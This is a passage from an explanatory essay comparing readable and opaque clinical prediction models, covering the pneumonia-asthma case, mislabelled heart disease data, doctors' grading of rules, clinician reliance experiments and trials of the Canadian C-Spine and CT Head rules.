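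| Rothman Index | Commercial score | 82.8% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial score | 80.8% |

NEWS2, which is free, matched the Rothman Index and beat Epic's index, both of which are paid products. But eCART beat NEWS2 by more than six points. At a sensitivity matched to a common NEWS alarm level, eCART's precision was 17.3% and the Epic index's was 6.3%, so nurses would answer far fewer false alarms with eCART than with the Epic index. Edelson and Churpek helped develop eCART, which is a reason to repeat the comparison independently, although it tested every system on the same patients.

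This is the strongest evidence here for an opaque predictor, but it doesn't isolate the effect of opacity, because eCART also uses laboratory results and changes over time, which NEWS2 doesn't use. An additive model with the same information might come much closer to eCART's accuracy, but the study didn't include one.

### Why a simple model is often among the best

Readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones, and the computer scientists Cynthia Rudin and Lesia Semenova have proposed a reason. They argue that for most tables of data, many different models are almost equally accurate, and a simple one is likely to be among them. They call the group of nearly best models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

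*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) explains when a simple model can be nearly as accurate as the best complex one. Suppose the best complex model is wrong about 15% of patients and a hospital would accept 16%. The Rashomon set is every model with an error of 16% or less. Suppose also that for any complex model, there is a simple one that gives a different answer for at most 1% of patients. The simple model closest to the best complex one is then wrong about at most 16%, so it belongs to the set. If simple models are rarer than this, a larger Rashomon set is still more likely to contain one, because any of its members might give nearly the same answers as a simple model.

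Noise enlarges the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best. Medical outcomes are usually noisy, in that two patients with identical records may have different outcomes because of chance or something nobody measured. No model can predict that part of the outcome, so a more complex model has less left to learn and is more likely to fit accidents in the training data.

The size of a Rashomon set is hard to measure, but a practical sign of a large one is that several very different algorithms reach about the same accuracy. It is then worth looking for a simple model that does too. Bin Tareaf and colleagues' survey fits this pattern, with ten models less than half a point apart. The foundation models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.83 with the additive model's, so here too, equally accurate models may disagree about individuals. But part of that difference may only reflect scale,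 because the researchers gave past heart attacks extra weight when training the additive model and could not do so for the foundation models.

The argument holds only if some simple model is nearly as accurate as the complex ones, and that depends on what counts as simple. If risk rises gradually with ten measurements, an additive model can come close to the best predictor, but a rule with three conditions can't. That would explain why CORELS trailed in Xu and colleagues' tests when the additive model mostly didn't. Results for additive models therefore don't show that short rules are just as accurate.

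Rules can also fail when the outcome has little noise and depends on a complicated combination of findings. In an extreme case, an artificial table called MONK-2, the answer is "yes" when exactly two of six columns have their first possible value. Writing this as if-then rules takes 15 rules with six conditions each. Cannistraci and Vogt found that predicting the answer also needs a deep network. When they replaced all but one of the main processing layers in six foundation models with a simple linear calculation, the average AUC fell by 12.8 points on this table, the largest loss on any table, but only slightly on most others.

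Those cut-down networks show that a simpler model can still be unreadable. The one-layer version of TabFM has about 71 million numbers in its remaining layer and the linear calculation, and nobody could follow a prediction through them.

Rudin and Semenova's case is also strongest for tables whose columns already mean something to a doctor, such as age or bilirubin. In a table made from an X-ray, each column would be the brightness of one pixel, and no short rule about individual pixels will find a fracture. A rule could still use a finding such as "fracture visible", but a radiologist or an opaque predictor would have to supply it.

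Even where a good simple model exists, a greedy or an exact search can miss it. The practical test is to train a strong opaque predictor and several readable models on the same columns, then compare them on enough new patients to detect a difference that would matter to the hospital. If the opaque model is clearly more accurate, the hospital gives up that difference in accuracy by using a readable model, at least until someone finds a better readable one.

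## What reading a model reveals, and what it misses

A doctor who can read a model may notice a fault that no test score would show. The best-known example comes from an American project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, their AUC was 86%, against 77% for logistic regression. A rule-learning program did less well, but the researchers could read its rules. One rule predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

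In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients, although doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably genuine. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked well enough to more than offset the added danger from asthma.

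The rule was therefore accurate for patients who had received this care but dangerous as a guide to who should receive it. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with prompt intensive care and 25% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die. For asthma patients, the records would contain only the 5% rate. A hospital that used these records to identify low-risk patients would send the asthma patients home, where their risk of death would be five times as high.

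No test on those records could have exposed the problem, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. A model that gave asthma patients a 5% risk would score better than one that gave them the 25% risk they would face at home. External validation would not have exposed the problem either, unless the second hospital treated asthma differently.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else might need correcting. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had also given asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and change it. The researchers had found the pattern by reading a rule, although Padmanabhan and colleagues cite the case as an error found in a black-box model.

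Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model, which has a separate curve for each measurement, to data from 14,199 of the pneumonia patients. Its AUC was 85.8%, slightly better than a random forest's 84.6%. Like the earlier rule learner, it gave a lower risk to patients with asthma. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The rule learner had missed the last two patterns, so reading one transparent model had not been enough to find every dangerous pattern in the data.

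The curves also revealed a fault in the records. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero. If a hospital gave the model a real heart rate of 80, the model would be making a prediction in a range where it had no training data.

An editor can repair an additive model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana warns that removing the asthma column from the data does not solve the problem, because the table also has columns for wheezing and chronic lung disease, and an algorithm without the asthma column can attribute some of the benefit of early treatment to those. Keeping the column during training puts more of the effect in one curve, where an editor can find it.

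The repair still depends on medical judgement. Deleting the curve gives asthma patients the same risk as similar patients without asthma, which doctors think is too low. The records can't show how much to raise it, because so few asthma patients went without prompt care. The edited model will probably also score slightly worse on the old records, even if it is safer. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would want the original curve.

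### A heart disease rule that reads backwards

The odd heart disease rule from Lotfian Delouee and colleagues predicts disease when maximum heart rate is above 149 and ST depression is 1.4 or less. Research on exercise testing confirms that both conditions normally make disease less likely. *Investigation on Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Physiological Parameters* reports that doctors generally treat an ST depression of 1 mm or more as abnormal, and that a heart rate that fails to rise enough during exercise predicts heart attacks and death. *Chronotropic incompetence and a higher frequency of myocardial ischemia in exercise echocardiography* calls this failure a marker of how badly the heart muscle lacks blood. The usual target is 85% of the maximum heart rate expected at the patient's age, often estimated as 220 minus age. By that estimate, anyone over 45 whose heart rate exceeds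 149 has reached the target.

The cut-off of 1.4 admits some patients with a mildly abnormal tracing. Exercise tests are also imperfect, with a sensitivity and specificity of 60% to 77% according to *Exercise Stress Testing in Clinical Cardiology*, so some people with narrowed arteries will do well on them. But patients with good results should have less disease than average. They do in the Cleveland table, where patients with disease averaged a maximum heart rate of about 140 and an ST depression of 1.6, compared with about 158 and 0.6 for those without.

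In the UCI Machine Learning Repository's coding, 1 means disease, so the printed rule is backwards. A truly reversed rule could not have scored 0.73, which leaves two likely causes. Someone may have printed the wrong outcome beside a sound rule, or the researchers may have used a copy of the table with reversed outcomes, as Alaswad and colleagues apparently did. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (Pattabhi, 2026) identifies two such copies on Kaggle, one with 386,000 downloads. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues cite the UCI version, but they report that 54% of patients are in the larger class, which fits either file, so the cause remains uncertain.

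Counting the patients in each class can expose a copy with reversed labels. The original table has 139 patients with heart disease out of 303. *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks* reports 165 with the disease in what it describes as the same table, so the labels in its file were almost certainly reversed. The researchers audited the data and found a duplicated record, but missed the reversal.

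Lotfian Delouee and colleagues defend their heart disease results by noting that cardiologists already use these measurements to judge risk. That is true, but it doesn't show that the rule uses them in the right direction. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that charts ranking measurements by importance omit direction. A printed rule includes the direction, but someone still has to check it.

The chest pain column has a separate error that went unnoticed for over 30 years. The UCI documentation says the codes run from 1 for typical angina (chest pain that comes on with exertion and eases with rest) to 4 for asymptomatic, but Pattabhi shows that they run the other way. The original Cleveland researchers published a regression in 1986, and Pattabhi could reproduce its coefficients from the UCI file only by reversing the chest pain codes. The raw records from the other three sites show whether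 each patient had the three features that define typical angina. Of 352 patients coded "asymptomatic", 335 had all three, while 22 of the 23 coded "typical angina" had none.

This changes what Antony and colleagues' rule means when it predicts heart disease for "asymptomatic" patients over 41 with a maximum heart rate of 159 or less. Those patients had typical angina, so the rule would not surprise a cardiologist. The earlier explanation, that doctors sent people without chest pain for an angiogram only when something else worried them, was wrong. Such selective referral may still explain why 30% of the 23 Cleveland patients who did have no pain had the disease, but the rule does not cover them.

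Other readers have made the same mistake. Pattabhi sampled papers that interpret models of these data and found 32 that stated whether a named type of chest pain raised or lowered the risk. Of these, 25 gave the wrong direction, 22 of them because of the documentation, and nine of those 22 gave a medical reason for the false pattern. The search required the word "asymptomatic", so the share of papers that give the wrong direction may be lower among other papers. None of the 124 papers that Pattabhi could read mentioned the error.

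Test scores did not reveal the naming error, because renaming a category does not change which patients are in it. Logistic regression made identical predictions with either set of names. But the error does affect language models that read the names. When Pattabhi gave three small language models only age, sex and chest pain type, the wrong names lowered their AUC by 12 to 33 percentage points. With all 13 measurements, AUC fell by at most 8 points.

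### Should a hospital insist on a transparent model?

In the 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin argues that a hospital should use a model whose calculation doctors can read, rather than an opaque predictor with a post-hoc explanation. If the explanation matched the predictor for every patient, the hospital could use the explanation and discard the predictor. If it doesn't match, some patients get a wrong account of how their prediction was calculated, and the doctor can't tell which patients they are. Rudin adds that transparent models are often about as accurate as opaque ones.

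In *Designing an explainable algorithm based on XGBoost and genetic algorithm*, Abkar, Mehrabi and colleagues (2026) use boosted trees to predict which COVID-19 patients need admission to hospital, then look for a short rule to justify each prediction. They report that the rules reproduce the predictor's behaviour with a fidelity above 75%, which leaves room for many mismatches. The program searches only among rules for the outcome the trees have already predicted. One rule supports admission for patients aged 62.3 or over with a fever and a D-dimer (a marker of blood clotting) of 1.7 or less. Another supports staying at home for patients aged 65.5 or over with a fever. A feverish 70-year-old with a D-dimer of 1 meets both rules, so the program could justify either prediction.

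The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), replies that medicine has never required this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. They relied on evidence that the treatments helped. Plausible theories have often led doctors to treatments that failed. London argues that hospitals should demand careful validation of a model for a specific task, rather than an explanation of how it works.

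The asthma case shows how demanding that validation has to be. The neural network passed its test on old records, so to find the problem a hospital would have needed to test the admission decisions themselves, probably in a trial. Such a trial might have sent asthma patients home, and reading the rules first was an easy way to see that danger. London is right that reading a model can't replace validation, but it can stop a bad model from reaching patients during validation.

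Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, object to post-hoc explanations for a different reason from Rudin's. They argue that these methods can't reliably justify a prediction for an individual patient and may give doctors and regulators false confidence. A heat map on a chest X-ray, for instance, shows which area most affected the output but not what the network detected there. A doctor who sees the lung highlighted can easily supply a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the prediction. Like London, Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on thorough validation.

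Lotfian Delouee and colleagues cite this warning but argue that it does not apply to their translated rules, because these are separate models with their own test results. That is a fair answer if a hospital uses the translated rule to make the prediction, but not if it predicts with the original rule and only displays the translated one beside the result, because the translated rule is then a post-hoc explanation.

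Rudin's objection about unfaithful explanations does not apply to a transparent model used by itself. London's demand for validation applies in full, since a rule can be easy to read and wrong about half its patients. The worry about false confidence applies in part, because a doctor who reads a rule sees the real calculation but can still invent a reason why it should be true, as happened in the nine papers on chest pain. Experiments on users are needed to measure how often doctors are misled in this way.

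### What the wording of a rule leaves out

Readers tend to catch surprising faults, because a false rule that sounds right gives them no reason to investigate. In Pattabhi's sample, seven papers gave a direction for chest pain that a cardiologist would accept, but at least six of them did not reflect the true coding. Two had apparently used a copy of the table in which the outcome was also reversed, so the two errors cancelled out. A reader would have approved those statements for the wrong reason. Checking whether a plausible rule is true requires counting outcomes among the patients it covers, in correctly labelled data.

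A condition can also stand in for something else. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It gave a lower risk to people with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in the past year, many of whom were dialysis patients who came in for regular care once or twice a week. Someone who read only "more than 100 outpatient visits" might conclude that frequent appointments keep people well in general. If the hospital moved dialysis to people's homes, the visits would disappear from the records and the condition would no longer cover those patients, even if their health had not changed.

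In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumped slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed how active patients were, what insurance they had and how soon they sought care. If they are right, the jump partly reflects American working life in the 1990s and might occur at a different age elsewhere. Readers can't tell from the curve whether the jump comes from retirement or ageing.

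The same problem can hide discrimination. A rule that uses a patient's insurance or postcode can treat groups differently without mentioning race or income, because insurance and postcode can be closely related to both. To detect this, a hospital has to compare how many patients the rule covers in each group and how often it is wrong about them, so the records used for checking must include race and sex even if the rule doesn't use them. Caruana would also keep these columns in the training data, as with asthma, so that an editor can see their effect and remove it. This helps with an additive model, but a short rule may use postcode and leave out race, so the editor has no race effect to remove.

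Abkar and colleagues found no significant differences in the boosted trees' error rates by sex, age or illness, but they did not test the rules shown to doctors as explanations. A hospital would need to test both, because the trees could be fair while the explanations were worse for one group.

A rule's "if" and "then" can also make an association look like a cause. One patient in the readmission study had a predicted risk of 93%, and the six largest contributions to it came from drugs, including three for cancer and one for nausea from chemotherapy. Withholding the anti-nausea drug would not keep that patient out of hospital. The drugs were signs of aggressive treatment for a cancer that was probably not responding. A rule built from the same records might well use these drugs as conditions, and it could predict accurately even though a doctor could not learn from it what to change.

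Finally, reading becomes impractical as a model grows. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues presented only the top six for each of three patients. A reader can in principle check every term, but might miss a dangerous one among thousands. A set of short rules is easier to read in full, though reading them one at a time won't reveal conflicts between them.

### When doctors grade the rules

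Some researchers ask doctors to judge learned rules before anyone uses them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference via Nonlinear Variable Decorrelation for Healthcare Applications*, did this for heart disease, cancer of the oesophagus, and cauda equina syndrome (compression of the nerves at the base of the spine). For each disease, three specialists scored every rule. The researchers compared the doctors' ranking with the importance each model gave the rules, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

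| | Heart disease | Oesophageal cancer | Cauda equina syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: agreement with doctors | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Wang and colleagues: accuracy | 96.0% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Logistic regression on rules: agreement with doctors | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression on rules: accuracy | 93.4% | 81.2% | 88.6% |

For cauda equina syndrome, the two models were almost equally accurate, but one gave weight to rules that the specialists valued and the other largely did not. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference, which is a good reason to show rules to doctors, particularly when a hospital is choosing between models with similar scores.

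Wang and colleagues label the agreement figures "causality", which claims too much because doctors' opinions are useful evidence about causes but not proof. The figures are also only moderate, and hard to judge without knowing how closely the three specialists agreed with one another. The UCI labels may have lowered the figure for heart disease. If the cardiologists saw rules linking "asymptomatic" chest pain to disease, they would have been right to mark those rules down, and the model would have lost agreement because of an error in the documentation.

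Abkar and colleagues had ten physicians review 80 rules for COVID-19 and decide which to keep. The final set had 40. The physicians were supposed to remove any rule with a cut-off in the wrong direction, but comparing the approved rules with the ranges the researchers report for their 1,278 patients shows how much such a review can miss.

| Approved rule | Prediction | Doctors' score | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
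| D-dimer 4.2 or more, lymphocytes 29.7% or more | Admit | 0.94 | The highest D-dimer in the data was 3.9 |
| High blood pressure, diabetes, oxygen saturation 74.3% or less | Admit | 0.91 | The lowest saturation in the data was 85.1% |
| D-dimer 4.0 or more, lymphocytes 14.4% or less | Do not admit | 0.89 | No patient qualifies, and both findings suggest severe illness |
| Age 65.5 or over, fever | Do not admit | 0.94 | Older patients are more likely to need admission |

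The first three rules cover nobody in the study, yet the printed coverage for each is between 23% and 26%. The doctors' scores also have a problem, because each is supposed to be the share of the ten physicians who rated the rule essential or desirable, and a share of ten people can't be 0.94. Some of these may be printing errors, but if so, the published rules are not the ones the physicians approved.

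A doctor also can't judge a rule's precision from its wording. In this study, 84% of patients did not need admission. If each rule's printed accuracy is its precision, 15 of the 20 rules that predict "do not admit" are less precise than predicting "do not admit" for everyone. Doctors gave the rule "no headache and a D-dimer of 1.1 or less" a score of 0.96, but its printed accuracy is 76.6%. The rule sounds reasonable because a low D-dimer is reassuring, but patients who meet it would need admission more often than average.

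Doctors' approval shows that a rule fits what they already believe, which helps to catch some nonsensical rules but also favours familiar rules over true ones. Rejecting every surprising rule would throw out real discoveries, while accepting any rule with a medical explanation would have let the chest pain error through.

Asking doctors why a pattern might appear in the records is more useful than asking whether they approve of it, provided someone then tests the answer. For asthma, the test would be to compare how quickly patients with and without asthma reached intensive care. For chest pain, the test was to look up the patients' symptoms in the raw files, which are in the same UCI archive as the table.

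## What clinicians do with a rule they can read

The doctors who graded those rules could consider each one without a patient waiting, whereas a doctor on a shift has less time and is thinking about one patient rather than the whole model. Supporters of readable rules often claim that doctors will understand them, trust them only as much as is warranted, and treat patients better as a result. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a doctor can understand a rule and still follow it when it is wrong.

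### Understanding a rule and believing it

"Interpretable Decision Sets" (2016) reports an early test of how well people understand such rules, with 47 Stanford students. The rules came from the records of about 150,000 patients with illnesses such as asthma, diabetes and leukaemia. Each student saw either a rule set or an ordered list of rules. The students then answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether two findings were enough to be sure of lung cancer, and described two groups of patients in their own words.

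| | Rule set | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions answered correctly | 97% | 82% |
| Average time per question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Correct written descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |

Students with the ordered list often forgot that a rule covered only the patients left over from earlier rules. A rule in the list had 8.5 conditions on average, including those implied by earlier rules, compared with 3.2 in the set, so length may explain part of the gap. The students were also taking a data-mining course and already knew how if-then rules work, so a tired doctor might do worse with either format.

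People sometimes find long rules more convincing than short ones, although researchers usually assume the opposite. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim asked 258 online workers to choose the more plausible rule from pairs containing a short and a long rule that covered a similar number of cases. The workers made 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs. They tended to prefer the longer rule when the subject was poisonous mushrooms or the quality of life in cities. Length made no clear difference for traffic accidents and films.

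Some workers had probably misread the word "and". In everyday English, "we invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, but in a rule "and" means both conditions must hold. When the researchers added questions about this to the entry quiz, the share of workers who failed it rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms. A nurse who made the same mistake with a clinical rule would apply it to too many patients.

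Doctors may like longer rules for a better reason, which is that a rule is easier to believe when it includes the findings they expect. Fürnkranz and his co-authors cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a model that showed a weight for every finding. Fürnkranz's *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning* gives an example from stroke. An ordinary search produced rules based on a disability score and fibrinogen, a clotting protein, while a search that favours longer rules added age, blood pressure and cholesterol, which a doctor would expect to see. The longer rule also requires more measurements and is not necessarily more accurate.

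Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that readable formats differ and that a format can be easy to apply without being convincing, but neither involved clinicians deciding how to treat a patient.

### Catching a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works notice when it goes wrong. In the study, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a weight and added up the results. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but the two versions made the same prediction for nearly every apartment.

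Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with its workings hidden. This made the participants' estimates less accurate on ordinary apartments, where the model's estimates were better than theirs.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. Participants who could see that weight corrected the estimate less than those who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average.

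Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected more of the error when they had to make their own estimate before seeing the model. A hospital could likewise flag patients with unusual values and ask for the doctor's opinion before showing the prediction.

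In the pneumonia case, researchers found the problem with asthma by reading a rule while examining a whole model for faults. The people pricing apartments were considering one apartment at a time, as a doctor considers one patient, so the two results don't contradict each other.

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested rules as explanations for advice on managing diabetes. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but they also seemed to persuade people to follow its advice even when it was wrong. People did no better at the task with the rules than with no explanation.

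Biased models can mislead clinicians too. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour's team, who later ran the study of deferral. In the experiment, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure and were right about 73% of the time without help. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

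Those explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays, not rules. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density, which clinicians had to connect with age. A printed rule would have included the condition "age 80 or over", which is much easier to question. The diabetes study is a reason to test this advantage before relying on it.

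### Recent experiments with clinicians

Many newer studies measure whether clinicians accept a model's advice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) compared three ways of presenting a prediction to clinicians: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with the chart and an explanation in clinical language. SHAP is a post-hoc method that estimates how much each measurement raised or lowered a prediction. Senior doctors moved 34% of the way from their own first answer towards the model's when they saw only the result, 57% with the chart, and 73% with the chart and explanation.

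An explanation in familiar terms is therefore persuasive, but whether it is useful depends on how often the advice is right and whether doctors can still reject it when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both. The 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. The results below compare advice with and without a supporting citation.

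| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

If the citations caused these changes, they raised accuracy by 43 points in the first situation and lowered it by 57 in the second. They would improve overall accuracy only if the first situation were at least a third more common than the second. The researchers sorted the answers by whether they had support and did not assign citations at random, so other differences between the answers may have contributed. The advice was text from a language model rather than a prediction from a patient table, but a condition such as "potassium above 5.5" could reassure a doctor in much the same way as a citation.

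Experience may affect how clinicians use a transparent system and whether it helps them. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney specialists and obstetricians used a system that showed a patient's risk and the records behind it. Senior clinicians checked those records much more actively than junior ones. With the system, the seniors' accuracy rose from 56% to 80%, while the juniors' fell from 73% to 60%. But the study had only five seniors and three juniors, and neither change was statistically significant. The results are a good reason to include junior staff in a larger trial, but they don't show that the system makes juniors less accurate.

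Explanations sometimes add little accuracy beyond what the prediction provides. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and an explanation, and the last gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reports similarly that explanations written by a language model did not make physicians significantly more accurate, but the physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. That could matter in a clinic, where a doctor who is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague.

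Clinicians' opinions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff praised SHAP charts, often because the charts matched their expectations, and one of them admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value is.

### Two rules tested in the same hospitals

The strongest evidence about patients comes from rules that researchers built for a single decision. The Canadian C-Spine Rule determines which alert, stable patients with a possible neck injury need an X-ray or scan. According to *Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics*, doctors first checked 8,924 patients for 20 standard findings. The researchers then combined the most reliable and predictive findings by recursive partitioning, as they had for the Ottawa ankle rules. A dangerous type of accident, for example, means the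 patient needs imaging. If the patient has no such high-risk factor, the doctor looks for a sign of low risk, such as having walked since the injury, and then asks the patient to turn their head.

In *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (2009), Stiell, Clement and colleagues randomly chose six of twelve Canadian hospitals to introduce the rule. Doctors there agreed to follow it, attended a one-hour session and received pocket cards. Whenever they requested imaging, they had to tick the rule's conditions on the form or give a reason for overriding it. The other six carried on as usual.

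The same team ran a sister trial in the same hospitals at about the same time. *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2010) used the same training and the same kind of form for a rule about head scans, but the results were very different.

| | Neck rule | Head rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,824 | 4,531 |
| Imaging rate in hospitals using the rule, before and after | 61.7%, 53.3% | 62.8%, 76.2% |
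| Imaging rate in the other hospitals, before and after | 52.8%, 58.9% | 67.5%, 74.1% |
| Cases in which doctors interpreted the rule correctly | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Images ordered although the doctor had marked the rule negative | 40 of 1,672 completed forms | 141 of 909 completed forms |
| Important injuries the rule flagged, where forms were complete enough | 23 of 23 | 88 of 88 |
| Important injuries missed | 0 | 0 |

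The neck rule changed practice. The imaging rate fell by 8.4 percentage points in hospitals that used the rule and rose by 6.1 points in the others, a difference of 14.5 points. The researchers found no missed injuries among the roughly 1,700 patients who had no imaging in the hospitals with the rule, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of missed injuries could still be as high as 0.2%.

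It is less certain whether patients benefited in other ways. The researchers had planned to measure length of stay, patient satisfaction and cost, but their funder cut the budget. They did show that imaging fell without an observed increase in harm. This matters because patients often wait for hours in a rigid collar until someone rules out a neck injury.

Doctors could read both rules and interpreted them about equally well, so readability can't explain why only one trial succeeded. The head rule's trial may have failed partly because the hospitals had little room to cut head scans. An earlier study had suggested that the rule could bring the scanning rate down to 62.4%, and the hospitals introducing it were already at 62.8%.

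Doctors also overrode the head rule on 16% of completed forms, compared with 2% for the neck rule. Even without those 141 scans, the scanning rate would have been about 67%, higher than before the trial. Stiell and colleagues suggest that in a crowded department, scanning a patient and sending them home can seem quicker than a thorough examination. Doctors are unlikely to follow even a clearly worded rule if it takes more work than the test it replaces.

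### An opaque system in live use

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) offers a partial comparison with an opaque system in ordinary practice. AI Consult used a language model to check clinicians' work during visits and mark serious concerns in red. It is not a predictor trained on a table of patient records, so it can't represent the boosted trees that hospitals might choose over a rule.

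Among clinicians who saw the warnings, the share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. It stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians who did not see them. The users had apparently learned to avoid common mistakes before any warning appeared. This measure depends on the system's own ratings of mistakes, although these broadly agreed with physicians' ratings. It is also a less direct measure of patients' health than a count of missed injuries.

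The neck trial found a similar lasting effect. After a year, the researchers removed the reminders and kept tracking imaging rates without telling the hospitals. Imaging stayed at 53.1% where doctors had used the rule and rose to 61.7% elsewhere. Clinicians can therefore learn from a system whether or not they can read its workings. But they can memorise all of a short rule and keep using it when the computer is off.

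Neither study compared a readable model with an opaque one, so neither shows which is better for patients. A fair trial would give some hospitals a readable rule and others an opaque model for the same decision, with the same staff training and reminders.

### Using a rule at the bedside

Clinicians can use a rule that needs no computer wherever the patient is. *Pragmatic Strategy Empowering Paramedics to Assess Low-Risk Trauma Patients*, the plan for a larger trial, notes that ambulances in Ontario carry half a million people with a possible neck injury to hospital each year. Paramedics routinely immobilise all of these patients, although fewer than 1% have a broken neck bone. The researchers had already taught triage nurses and, in Ottawa, paramedics to use the neck rule, so that low-risk patients could travel without a collar and backboard. An opaque predictor could run on a phone, but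 someone would have to enter the findings, and a paramedic who has already checked them can apply the rule directly.

A doctor can also explain a readable rule to the patient. "You can walk and the bone isn't tender, so a fracture is very unlikely" is easier to discuss than a risk of 1.4% from a computer. Patients may accept this kind of reasoning, though the evidence is slight and indirect. In the neck trial, doctors recorded only two cases of a patient insisting on an X-ray, but they rarely recorded any reason for overriding the rule.

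*Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* reports interviews with clinicians about a model that predicts death within six months in people with advanced cancer. One clinician worried about quoting a figure to a patient who might then die sooner than predicted. A readable rule would leave the doctor with the same problem, because knowing which findings led to a prediction doesn't make the outcome certain.

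### Overriding and bending the rule

A written rule can include its own limits. The head rule, for example, does not apply to children under 16 or to patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents clotting. A doctor who sees that on the card knows to ignore a negative result for such a patient. An opaque predictor would still estimate a risk for that patient unless someone had programmed it not to.

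Overriding a rule is harder to justify for patients within those limits. None of the 40 patients who had neck imaging against the rule had an important injury. The head injury rule flagged all 88 important brain injuries among patients with usable forms, so the extra scans found none that correct use of the rule would have missed. Doctors may have had other good reasons for ordering these scans, but they seldom wrote them down, so a hospital that wants to learn from overrides has to require doctors to record their reasons.

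Doctors can also change a rule's result without openly overriding it. The most common mistakes with the neck rule were recording a dangerous accident when there had been none, and overlooking a rear-end collision or the fact that a patient had walked. All of these mistakes make imaging more likely. Stiell and colleagues suggest that the rule's complexity may have caused them, or that some doctors wanted the image anyway. The word "dangerous" is open to interpretation even though the researchers defined it. In the head trial, doctors also exaggerated how dangerous accidents had been.

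The forms can't show how common this is. Doctors filled them in when they requested neck imaging, so the figures include misreadings that led to an unnecessary X-ray but not those that sent a patient home without one. The Ottawa ankle trial offers some evidence of the second kind, since doctors had applied the rule correctly in only one of its seven missed fractures. Doctors have less room to bend an opaque predictor that takes its measurements straight from the laboratory, though they can still ignore it.

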